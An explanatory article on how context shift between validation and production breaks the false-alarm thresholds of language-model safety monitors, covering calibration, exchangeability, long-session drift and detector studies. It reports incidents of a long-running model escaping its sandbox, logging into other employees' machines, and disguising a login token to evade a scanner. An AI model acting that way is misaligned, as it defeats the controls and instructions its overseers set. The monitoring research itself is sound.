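# Context shift between validation and production in language model monitoring

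## What a monitor's reference is and what it assumes

Companies that deploy a language model often run a monitor, a system that scores the model's inputs, outputs or internal states and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Developers usually choose the threshold before release, using validation data they have collected and checked. This data, with the scores and statistics they compute from it, is the monitor's reference. The model's context is all the input it has when it produces its next output: its instructions, the user's messages, the results of any tools and its own earlier outputs. Context shift is a difference between the distributions of contexts in validation and production. It arises because users and tools change, and because the model's replies become part of its later context. A threshold that worked in validation may then cause the monitor to flag too many harmless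 cases or miss harmful ones.

Machine-learning engineers faced a version of this problem before language models became common. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, distinguishes monitoring, which runs continuously on live data, from testing, which typically happens at separate points before deployment under controlled conditions. Using a reference means applying results from testing to monitoring, which requires assumptions.

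### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. A monitor scores each conversation from 0 to 1, and a high score suggests that the assistant is helping with fraud or leaking another customer's data. Before release, staff collect 10,000 conversations and confirm that all are harmless. They also gather a smaller set of harmful conversations to see what the monitor misses.

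The score might come from a second language model that reads the transcript, or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe turns the activations for a prompt into one number, and the system can intervene if that number exceeds a threshold τ. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

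Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. If the shop can tolerate a false positive rate of 5 percent, it sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the 10,000 harmless scores. If that threshold is 0.62, about 500 of the harmless validation conversations score above it, and the monitor will flag any production conversation that does too. Choosing a threshold from reference data to meet a stated error rate is called calibration.

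Small errors in the false positive rate can create a lot of extra work for analysts. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1 percent of them phishing. A false positive rate of 1 percent sends about 500 legitimate emails to analysts every day, and a rate of 1.5 percent sends about 750.

Researchers often summarise a monitor with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

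AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) objects that monitors are deployed with a threshold, not an AUROC. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, whereas a threshold set for a 5 percent false alarm rate depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. In one of the paper's tests, on an agent that had read injected malicious instructions, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the attack at least once.

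The shop must also decide what counts as one case. If the monitor scores each reply separately and flags 5 percent of harmless replies, a harmless conversation with ten replies has ten chances to raise an alarm. Gao calculates that if those chances are independent, 40.1 percent of such conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰) raise at least one alarm, rising to 64.2 percent with twenty replies. One remedy is to give each conversation a single score, the highest among its replies, and take the 95th percentile of those scores. This works for conversations about as long as those in the reference. If production conversations are longer, their highest scores tend to rise even if nothing else changes.

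A percentile is also hard to place when many scores are identical. When Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing, it returned only ten distinct values across their whole collection. With a limit of 1 percent on legitimate emails flagged, the threshold they could justify flagged 0.1 percent of them and caught 56.4 percent of the phishing and spam. A fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller model, returned 1,176 distinct values and caught 99.5 percent under the same limit.

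### The exchangeability assumption

The shop calculates the 95th percentile from conversations it already has. To apply it to new conversations, the shop has to assume that the reference and production cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them in any way would not change their joint distribution (*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning*, 2025).

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Suppose a new harmless conversation is added to the 10,000 from validation and all 10,001 are sorted by score. If they are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new one is equally likely to land in any position, so its chance of being in the top 500 is 500 in 10,001, just under 5 percent. It lands there exactly when its score exceeds the 500th highest validation score, so the threshold is set at that score. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) states the same result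 as a lemma about quantiles. This result underlies conformal prediction, a family of methods that use the ranks of past scores to guarantee error rates.

The argument holds even if the monitor cannot distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. A monitor that assigned scores at random would also flag 5 percent of harmless conversations, but it would miss about 95 percent of harmful ones. Bista and colleagues therefore list the detection rate among the things their method does not guarantee.

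The 5 percent is also an average over all the reference sets the shop might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that someone with only one set may have an unlucky one, which would put the true false positive rate above 5 percent. Larger sets make the rate vary less. Its standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 independent harmless conversations and about 0.2 points with 10,000.

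Gao sets out a stricter rule for a team that wants 95 percent confidence that its own threshold will flag no more than 5 percent of harmless conversations. With 10,000 harmless conversations, the rule moves the threshold from the 500th highest score to roughly the 464th. With fewer than 59, no finite threshold can meet the 5 percent limit at that confidence. The weaker guarantee, that the false-alarm rate will stay within the limit on average, needs only 19. Gao adds that the stricter rule requires independent cases, and that exchangeability alone is not enough. Forty conversations with the same customer therefore shouldn't be counted as forty independent cases.

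*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists several ways exchangeability fails in practice. Developers may update the agent after calibration, the mix of queries may drift, or an adversary may choose queries after seeing the calibration data. Bista and colleagues show that if the total variation distance between harmless cases in calibration and in production is ε, the false positive rate is at most the budget plus ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At a distance of 0.10, the shop's false positive rate could be as high as 15 percent instead of 5 percent. This is a worst case, since a shift that doesn't affect the monitor's scores doesn't raise the false positive rate. But real shifts do affect scores. *Beyond AUROC* (2026)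 found that thresholds set on curated prompts exceeded their false positive target on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

### What the reference data is for

"Reference" can mean the data used to shape a monitor's score or the data used to set its threshold. Data that shapes the score trains the probe or helps its developers choose between designs. Threshold data should be separate, because a probe tends to score a harmless conversation it was trained on lower than a new one of the same kind, so a threshold set on training examples will be too low. Bista and colleagues recommend training the scorer, validating it, freezing it, calibrating it on harmless examples it has not seen, and only then deploying it. Any later update to the scorer requires calibrating again on a fresh set.

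Kramár and colleagues also keep their training, validation and test prompts separate. They choose the threshold on the validation set, but they do so by minimising a weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates rather than by fixing a false positive budget. Long prompts appear only in their test data, partly because training on them takes a lot of compute. The test therefore measures how well a threshold chosen on short prompts works on long ones.

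Checking the data can also bias it. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed harmless examples are not a random sample of harmless traffic, because they come from cases that a system cleared automatically, an analyst reviewed or a customer confirmed. If the shop's staff threw out every conversation they found hard to judge, the remaining 10,000 are probably easier to judge than real traffic. The threshold would then already be too low at release, before any customer had changed their behaviour.

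A reference can also include a record of how the model usually responds, for comparison over time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (October 2026) describe how to build one in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. They fix the model, prompt and sampling settings, run the prompt many times in fresh sessions, group answers that mean the same thing, and record the share of each outcome. Repeating the procedure later gives a second distribution. They measure the change between the two with total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, both of which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

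Suppose the shop sends its assistant the same complaint about a damaged parcel 100 times. The assistant offers a refund 70 times, a replacement 20 times and a human agent 10 times. Six months later, the counts are 50, 40 and 10. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share, is 0.20. Since the prompt was the same, a difference too large to be sampling noise suggests that the model changed.

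Live conversations seldom repeat word for word, so most contexts have too few responses to form a distribution. For production data that is varied or scarce, Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest grouping interactions into semantic classes. They acknowledge that this adds the assumption that interactions within a class are equivalent.

Their own experiments suggest that this is a strong assumption. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best album ever, 50 times per condition. At their lowest temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is), the model's answer was *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90 percent of runs. When an earlier message said that the user was American, the figure fell to 36 percent. The way the information was presented also mattered. With a Nigerian user, the answers varied when the nationality came in a separate message before the question, but all 300 runs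 gave the same answer when both came in one prompt. A person sorting conversations by topic would probably have put all of these in one class.

For the shop, the danger is that the mix of requests within a class changes. Suppose the class "refund requests" covers damaged parcels, where the assistant grants 80 percent of refunds, and late parcels, where it grants 20 percent. If the two are equally common, the refund rate for the class is 50 percent. If late parcels grow to four-fifths of the class, the rate falls to 32 percent. This is a shift of 0.18 from the stored distribution, although the assistant treats each kind of request exactly as before.

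A stored distribution can also miss rare behaviour. In one condition, Garcia-Lorite and Merino saw seven different outcomes in 50 runs and eleven in 300. Something the model does once in a thousand runs could easily be absent from the distribution, and it may be what a safety monitor is meant to catch.

### Where a context comes from

The refund example mixes up a change in the model's inputs with a change in its behavior. Writing out how a context forms helps separate the two. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), a paper on the safety of agents that use tools, describes how each action and the resulting tool output are added to the history that the model sees at the next step. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call what the model generates "actions" and what comes from outside "observations".

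Let o₁ be the assistant's instructions and the customer's first message, a₁ the assistant's first output, o₂ the customer's answer or a tool result, and so on. The first context, c₁, is just o₁. The second, c₂, consists of o₁, a₁ and o₂. The probability of the third context is

P(c₃) = E(o₁) · π(a₁ | c₁) · E(o₂ | c₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | c₂) · E(o₃ | c₂, a₂)

The E terms are the probabilities of what users and tools supply, and the π terms are the probabilities of what the model supplies. Each further step adds one E term and one π term. The E terms after the first depend on the model's earlier outputs, because a customer answers the question the assistant asked and a tool returns the record the assistant requested. *BACAM* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for merging specialised agents, draws the practical conclusion that fixed prompts, or conversations recorded from another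 model, may not cover the histories a model reaches by itself.

Context shift means that P(c) differs between validation and production. A change in either the E terms or the π terms can cause it. If customers start pasting in long email threads, the E terms change. If the 10,000 validation conversations came from human support staff, the π terms in validation described the staff rather than the assistant. Text is on-policy if the model under study produced it, and off-policy if it came from another model, a person or a script.

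The distinction applies to each part of a conversation separately. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, count responses from earlier versions of a model as off-policy for the current one. They also point out that a new action after a replayed history does not make that history the model's own. For example, the shop might take a conversation from its old human-run chat service, cut it off just before the response it wants to study, and let the assistant write the next reply. That reply is on-policy, but the recorded context before it, called the prefix, is still off-policy.

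Model change is a difference in how the model responds to the same context, that is, in π(a | c) with c fixed. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) isolates a mild form of it by keeping the trained models and the questions the same and changing only the temperature and numerical precision. Its method produces sets of answers meant to contain the correct one 90 percent of the time. In one comparison across eight models, the sets contained the correct answer 90.2 percent of the time when calibration and deployment used the same settings, and 63.9 percent on average when the settings differed. A threshold on a probe could fail in the same way, because such settings can alter the activations the probe reads.

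Over a whole conversation, a model change also produces context shift, because P(c) includes the π terms. Suppose the old assistant asked for an order number in 90 percent of first replies and a new version asks in 30 percent. If customers always comply, the share of second contexts that contain an order number falls from 90 to 30 percent, even though customer behavior has not changed. Only the first context is unaffected. To measure model change alone, an operator has to run both versions on the same prefixes.

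The wider literature on drift has similar terms, but they don't exactly match the ones used here. Leest and colleagues use "feature drift" for a change in the distribution of inputs, which corresponds to context shift. They use "concept drift" for a change in the correct answer for a given input. For the shop's monitor, concept drift would occur if a new refund policy made a previously acceptable reply harmful, with the same customers and the same assistant.

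The separation becomes harder when production contains contexts that validation lacked. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in outcomes given inputs is ill-defined when the two sets of data do not cover the same inputs. If the shop begins selling insurance after release, its logs contain no earlier replies to insurance questions, so the shop cannot use them to determine whether the assistant answers those questions differently than it would have before. It could find out only by asking the old version the new questions, if it had kept that version.

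## How a production model comes to meet contexts that validation did not contain

A shop that decides to sell insurance knows that its assistant will soon get questions about insurance. Most new contexts arise without such a decision, from customers, tools, or what the assistant itself said earlier in the conversation.

### New users, new topics and longer conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that as ChatGPT's user base grew, people began to use it for deeply personal decisions as well as for search, coding and writing. A validation set collected before this change would contain fewer conversations about such decisions.

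A topic can also be missing from validation data because it is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain one such message on average, and about 37 percent of samples that size would contain none. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations it selects because they are likely to go wrong, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. This selection covers the rare topic, but the test set no longer resembles production.

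Operators also change the context when they edit the assistant's instructions, and a model's results under one set of instructions do not reliably predict how it behaves under another. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers played by a language model. The chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the safety criteria without special instructions and 24.9 percent when the instructions gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety.

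Production contexts can also be much longer than the ones used in validation. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, which had between 28 and 2,484 user turns. In one session with 1,242 user turns, the agent took 9,643 steps. In 42 of the sessions, the software had compacted the transcript at least once, replacing older parts with a shorter version. A team that validates only on ten-turn conversations has no example of a compacted transcript, or of a context full of old error messages.

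A context can contain material from other conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a feature that, in rare, high-risk cases, gives ChatGPT short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier chats. Validation data from before this feature contains no such notes.

### Tool results that depend on outside state

The same request to the same assistant can lead to a different context on a different day, because the data a tool returns can change. If the courier's tracking service worked throughout validation, the shop's reference contains no failed lookups. When the service later goes down for an afternoon, hundreds of conversations contain a failed lookup at once.

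OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a model built to work alone for long periods. When an expected resource was missing, the model began logging in to other machines, and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. OpenAI listed this among the low-severity cases that its new safeguards missed.

Tools can also bring instructions into a model's context. OpenAI staff had the same model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions asked entrants to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, after spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in. Other contestants then used the method it had posted, and so did Anthropic's Opus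 4.7 when the company Prime Intellect tested it on the same contest. One model's output had therefore reached another model's context through a public website.

### Users who adapt to the model

Users respond to what a model says, and different models say different things. Mock and colleagues ran each simulated conversation between a teenager and a chatbot until the chatbot refused a request or set a limit. They then continued copies of the conversation in several ways, including one in which the teenager accepted the limit and one in which the teenager pushed back. Without the special instructions, pushing back raised the failure rate on limits about diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the increase appeared in more than 80 percent of the chatbots.

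The comparison was possible only where the chatbot had set a limit. A chatbot that gives in immediately never encounters users arguing with its refusal. If its developer makes the next version stricter, that version will often encounter such users, but the old version's logs will contain few examples of them.

Adaptation can also build up over weeks. Researchers call an effect performative when deploying a model changes the behavior of the people it serves, and therefore the data it receives. The shop's assistant grants refunds for damaged parcels far more often than for late ones. Suppose customers tell each other about this, and some whose parcels were late begin to write that their parcels were damaged. The assistant's policy has then shifted the contexts it receives, even though the policy hasn't changed.

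Some evidence suggests that people change in response to an assistant. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, in which participants given a deliberately flattering assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The paper also cites a study of screening interviews with a virtual human, in which people who believed the interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves. If the shop validates its monitor on conversations with human staff, the validation may therefore miss things that customers tell only a machine.

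These studies show that people's inclinations depend on the system they are using. They don't measure how the messages to one deployed assistant change over months, which the shop would need to know to predict its own context shift.

### The model's own outputs as input

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in existing text. During this training, the earlier tokens always come from that text, even where the model would have chosen differently. In use, each token the model generates becomes part of the context for the next one. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. Later training on the model's own outputs reduces the mismatch for the kinds of task and the lengths that the training includes.

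The best-known analysis of the problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose the program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings contain few cases of a car halfway off the road, because the driver seldom let that happen. One bad turn puts the program in a situation that the recordings rarely cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

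Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let T be the number of steps, called the horizon. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert gets into, and J the expected total cost of a run, where a single step costs between 0 and 1. Then

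J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner is on the expert's path, so its chance of making a first mistake within T steps is at most Tε. In the worst case, that mistake ruins the whole run, adding at most T to the total loss. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

The result is an upper limit that assumes nothing about what the learner does away from the expert's path. Many tasks stay far below it. But Ross and colleagues also give a formula for a case, due to Kääriäinen, in which mistakes do grow this way. In that case, a program predicts a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. The formula fits yes-or-no outputs where one wrong output makes all the later ones wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. If the program has an error rate of 1 percent when the previous output is correct, it makes an average of 0.52 mistakes over 10 steps and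 28.7 over 100, so ten times as many steps produce about 55 times as many mistakes. If someone corrected each output before the next step, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

Ross and colleagues prove a better limit for tasks that allow recovery. It uses the learner's error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. It also assumes that one mistake adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. The limit becomes

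J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

With 100 steps, an error rate of 1 percent and u equal to 3, the added cost is at most 3. If the expert can't repair the damage, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. In the shop, u is small for a badly worded reply, which the next reply can correct, and large for a refund to a fraudster.

To use this limit, a developer needs a low error rate on the learner's own path, and recordings of the expert cannot provide one. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing data in rounds:

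1. Train a first learner on recordings of the expert.
2. Run the learner and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new learner on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the version that did best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to T, at least one version will have an error rate on its own path close to the lowest that any single policy could have achieved on all the situations collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex and bounded loss function, and its simplest version also assumes unlimited data in every round. The method also needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation, including ones the expert would never have got into. On-policy distillation, which Song and Zheng survey,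 applies a similar idea to language models by having a teacher model give feedback on text that the student model writes.

The shop can do the equivalent by letting the new assistant hold conversations, having staff judge which of them are harmful, and putting the results in the reference. The reason for collecting data this way is the same, since some of the contexts do not exist until the assistant has run. The theorem concerns a learner's mistakes, so it does not cover a monitor's alarms. Statisticians model data that depend on an earlier fitted model as feedback covariate shift, which is discussed later under reweighting.

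### How often a conversation leaves familiar ground

Suppose each turn has a 1 percent chance of taking a conversation into contexts unlike anything in the reference data. The chance that this happens at least once in n turns is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6 percent for 10 turns and 63.4 percent for 100. Ten-turn tests could therefore show almost no trouble even if most hundred-turn conversations in production reach such contexts.

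Leaving once is not the same as staying away. If a conversation outside familiar ground also has some chance of returning on each turn, the share that is outside at any given moment levels off:

| Turn | Never returns | 2 percent chance of returning per turn | 20 percent chance of returning per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 26.1% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 31.7% | 4.8% |

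The simple product therefore overstates the problem when conversations recover quickly. Unlike a car that returns to the middle of the road, a conversation keeps its odd turn in the transcript, so it recovers only in the sense that the turn stops affecting what comes next. Whether that happens depends on the task. It is plausible when a customer moves on to a new question, and less so when the assistant has misread an order and bases each later reply on the misreading.

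Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, found that the effect of task length differed greatly between kinds of work. They gave ten open-source models 396 tasks, which would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours, and scored the share of each task that the model completed. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it changed little, from 0.74 to 0.71. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so compounding mistakes may not explain the whole fall in software engineering. But the nearly flat result in document processing is hard to reconcile with a fixed chance of failure at every step.

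Khanal and colleagues also point out that errors tend to cluster, because a confused agent usually stays confused. The simple product is valid only if turns are independent. If the same number of errors falls in fewer conversations, 1 − 0.99ⁿ overestimates the share of conversations affected and does not measure how badly those conversations go.

### Why an older model's conversations are not enough

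A developer with a new model often has a large archive of users' conversations with the old model. Every prefix in the archive is off-policy for the new model, and the users were responding to the old model, so the archive is a worse source of validation data than its real users and topics make it seem.

Suppose the shop's old assistant passed the customer to a human agent whenever the refund tool returned an error, while the new assistant tries again. After three failed attempts, the new assistant's context contains three errors and messages from a customer who is losing patience. The archive contains no such context, and collecting more conversations with the old assistant wouldn't add one. The shop could replay an archived conversation up to the first error and see that the new assistant tries again. To see what happens after that, the shop has to let the new assistant continue, with a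 live tool and someone to answer as the customer.

OpenAI's long-running model shows how much a change like this can matter. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a sandbox limit, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces, and reassembled them at runtime. It wrote in both its comments and its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured failures of this kind, and the company paused internal access to the model. It concluded that evaluations should match the distribution and length of the work a model does in deployment.

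### Changes in behavior within long sessions

New contexts matter more to a monitor if they change how the model behaves. Ding and colleagues tested whether they do, using their coding sessions. They copied the context at a chosen point, asked the copy a question unrelated to the task, and then discarded it so that the question could not affect the session. The main set of five questions asked the model about itself as a programmer, such as which programming language it liked best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0, for a personal opinion with no hedging, to 3, for a standard assistant's answer that it has no preferences. As a control, Ding and colleagues asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The model is the same in both cases, so a gap between the scores comes from the context and not from a change in the model.

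In the main comparison, 23 models from ten organizations read the 9,643-step session, all but one of them at 12 different points. For 17 of the models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost zero for Claude Opus 4.1. On plain factual questions, such as 7 times 8, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no gap.

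The change appeared early in a session rather than building up turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, while Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 0.04 after five steps and 0.68 after 25. Across all 57 sessions, tested with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Compacting the transcript did not reliably remove it. Real sessions from unrelated work had about the same effect, so the cause seems to be working material in general rather than the history of one session. For this kind of change, validating on the first few dozen steps of real sessions could reveal much of what validating on single questions would miss.

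The size of the effect is less certain. For Sonnet 5, the average gap over the 57 sessions was 0.165 with the main judge, but five different judges gave averages from −0.116 to 0.166. The difference is clearer in reply length, which can be measured without a judge. When Ding and colleagues asked four Anthropic models for one command with no introduction, the replies were 4.5 to 7.3 times as long after real sessions as after filler, even among replies that obeyed the format. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest of any model, and GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01.

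All 23 models in the main comparison were given a transcript from a Claude session, so most of them were continuing text they had not generated. How far each model drifts in a long session of its own remains untested. The drift was easy to reverse. On Sonnet 5, a reminder of about 78 tokens, which told the model it was an AI assistant and gave an example of a short answer, raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. An exchange with the same structure about unit conversions raised it to 2.00, so part of the recovery came from adding a new exchange, whatever its content.

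OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, but gave no figure for how often this happened.

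In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable on a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In May 2026, it reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Both sets of results come from OpenAI's own difficult cases, and the May figures lack a starting level, so they do not show how often the model still fails. In July, OpenAI added that its models had been worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

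In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, at different depths in therapy transcripts and synthetic ones. They asked 49 language models and eight clinicians to classify the statements, a task close to what a monitor does. The models' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell as the conversation got deeper in every family of models. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns, although eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored them at 200 turns. The content of the conversation also mattered, so length alone did not explain the decline. Repeating the instructions recovered 89 percent of the typical loss in therapy transcripts and 38 percent in adversarial ones.

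Peart and colleagues kept conversation length fixed and changed only where the information appeared. With three mental health support workers, they wrote conversations about everyday tasks in which a user drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The hints came either together in the 21st message or one at a time from the first message to the 21st. GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59 percent of conversations when the hints came together and in 3 percent when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5's rate fell only from 97 to 87 percent. The support workers expected almost the same response either way. Peart and colleagues ran the models without system prompts or the safety systems that a product might add, so the rates in real products may differ.

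A monitor that scores each message separately has the same difficulty, because none of the five hints indicates a crisis by itself. For this reason, the monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session when the sequence looks wrong.

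## Checking whether a validated threshold keeps its false alarm rate

The shop can measure how new contexts change its false positive rate without knowing which contexts are new. It runs the released monitor, with the threshold still at 0.62, on a fresh sample of harmless production conversations and counts the alarms. If 130 of 1,000 conversations trigger an alarm, the realised false positive rate is 13 percent, against a budget of 5 percent.

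The threshold has to stay fixed, because recalculating it on the new sample would bring the rate back to 5 percent and hide the shift. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses this protocol on three published detectors of prompt injection (instructions planted in the text a model reads). It sets each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on ordinary harmless prompts, then applies that threshold unchanged to every other test set.

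Some difference between the validation and production false alarm rates is due to chance. With 1,000 conversations and a true rate of 5 percent, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a rate of 6 percent but not 13 percent. Setting the threshold on a small sample adds more noise.

The sample should contain only harmless cases, so someone has to check it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for agents, warns that the share of traffic a monitor blocks is not an estimate of its false alarm rate, and that estimating the rate requires known labels or independent review. When harm is rare, though, the share flagged is close to the false alarm rate. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, harmful prompts add at most 0.01 percentage points to the share flagged. That is negligible if the allowed false alarm rate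 is 5 percent, but not if it is very small.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's system for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set thresholds for earlier versions to refuse or flag 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. They tested the final system by shadow deployment, which means running a monitor on live traffic without letting it act. It flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38 percent for the previous generation. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every harmful one, a fifth of its flags would be correct.

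A test on harmless prompts chosen to be difficult does not measure the false alarm rate in production. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), Shire and Kim selected harmless prompts on security topics from public collections to provoke false alarms. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on held-out data flagged about a third of them, and Shire and Kim say that this result does not estimate the rate in deployment.

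### Thresholds set on curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* contains the fullest test of whether thresholds carry over from curated prompts to real ones. The researchers set each threshold to allow at most 5 percent false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts from real users, 500 from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat.

Four of the detectors use a model's internals. MTK compares a prompt's representation at each layer with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect analyses hidden states, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth detector, a simple baseline, measures how improbable the text is (its perplexity). The table gives the percentage of harmless ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

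| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

The researchers calculate that with only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a false alarm rate of up to roughly 9 percent. Sixteen of the 20 results are above that. Rates on WildChat were similar, such as 20.0 percent for MTK on Llama-2 and 9.6 to 28.6 percent for GradSafe.

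The threshold is too low because Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, part of this gap may arise because Dolly prompts also helped to build the score, but that can't explain the result for perplexity, which uses no such examples. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safeguards) changed little, so a few suspicious prompts don't explain the gap either. Real traffic may contain more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, found a higher rate of toxic content in it than in Dolly and four other datasets.

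Synthetic conversations can be an even worse guide. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) adapted GradSafe to conversations by scoring three user turns at a time and keeping the highest score. They chose a threshold using 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written on topics such as cooking and travel. The threshold flagged 8.7 percent of those conversations and 90.9 percent of 2,000 from WildChat. Length explains some of the difference, because most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns and longer conversations have more chances to produce a high score. Some of the WildChat alarms may also have been justified, since the researchers found jailbreak templates in the sample and left them in.

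A threshold's false alarm rate can rise even when the tasks stay the same. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a monitor that flags an email agent's reply if it closely resembles text the agent has retrieved. Xiao set a separate threshold for each of two models, using 192 legitimate replies from each, and neither threshold flagged any of them. On another 192 legitimate replies per model, the thresholds flagged 15 (8 percent) for one model and 69 (36 percent) for the other. Both sets covered the same four kinds of task, such as quoting a record or reusing a template, and differed only in the wording of the requests and the format of the records.

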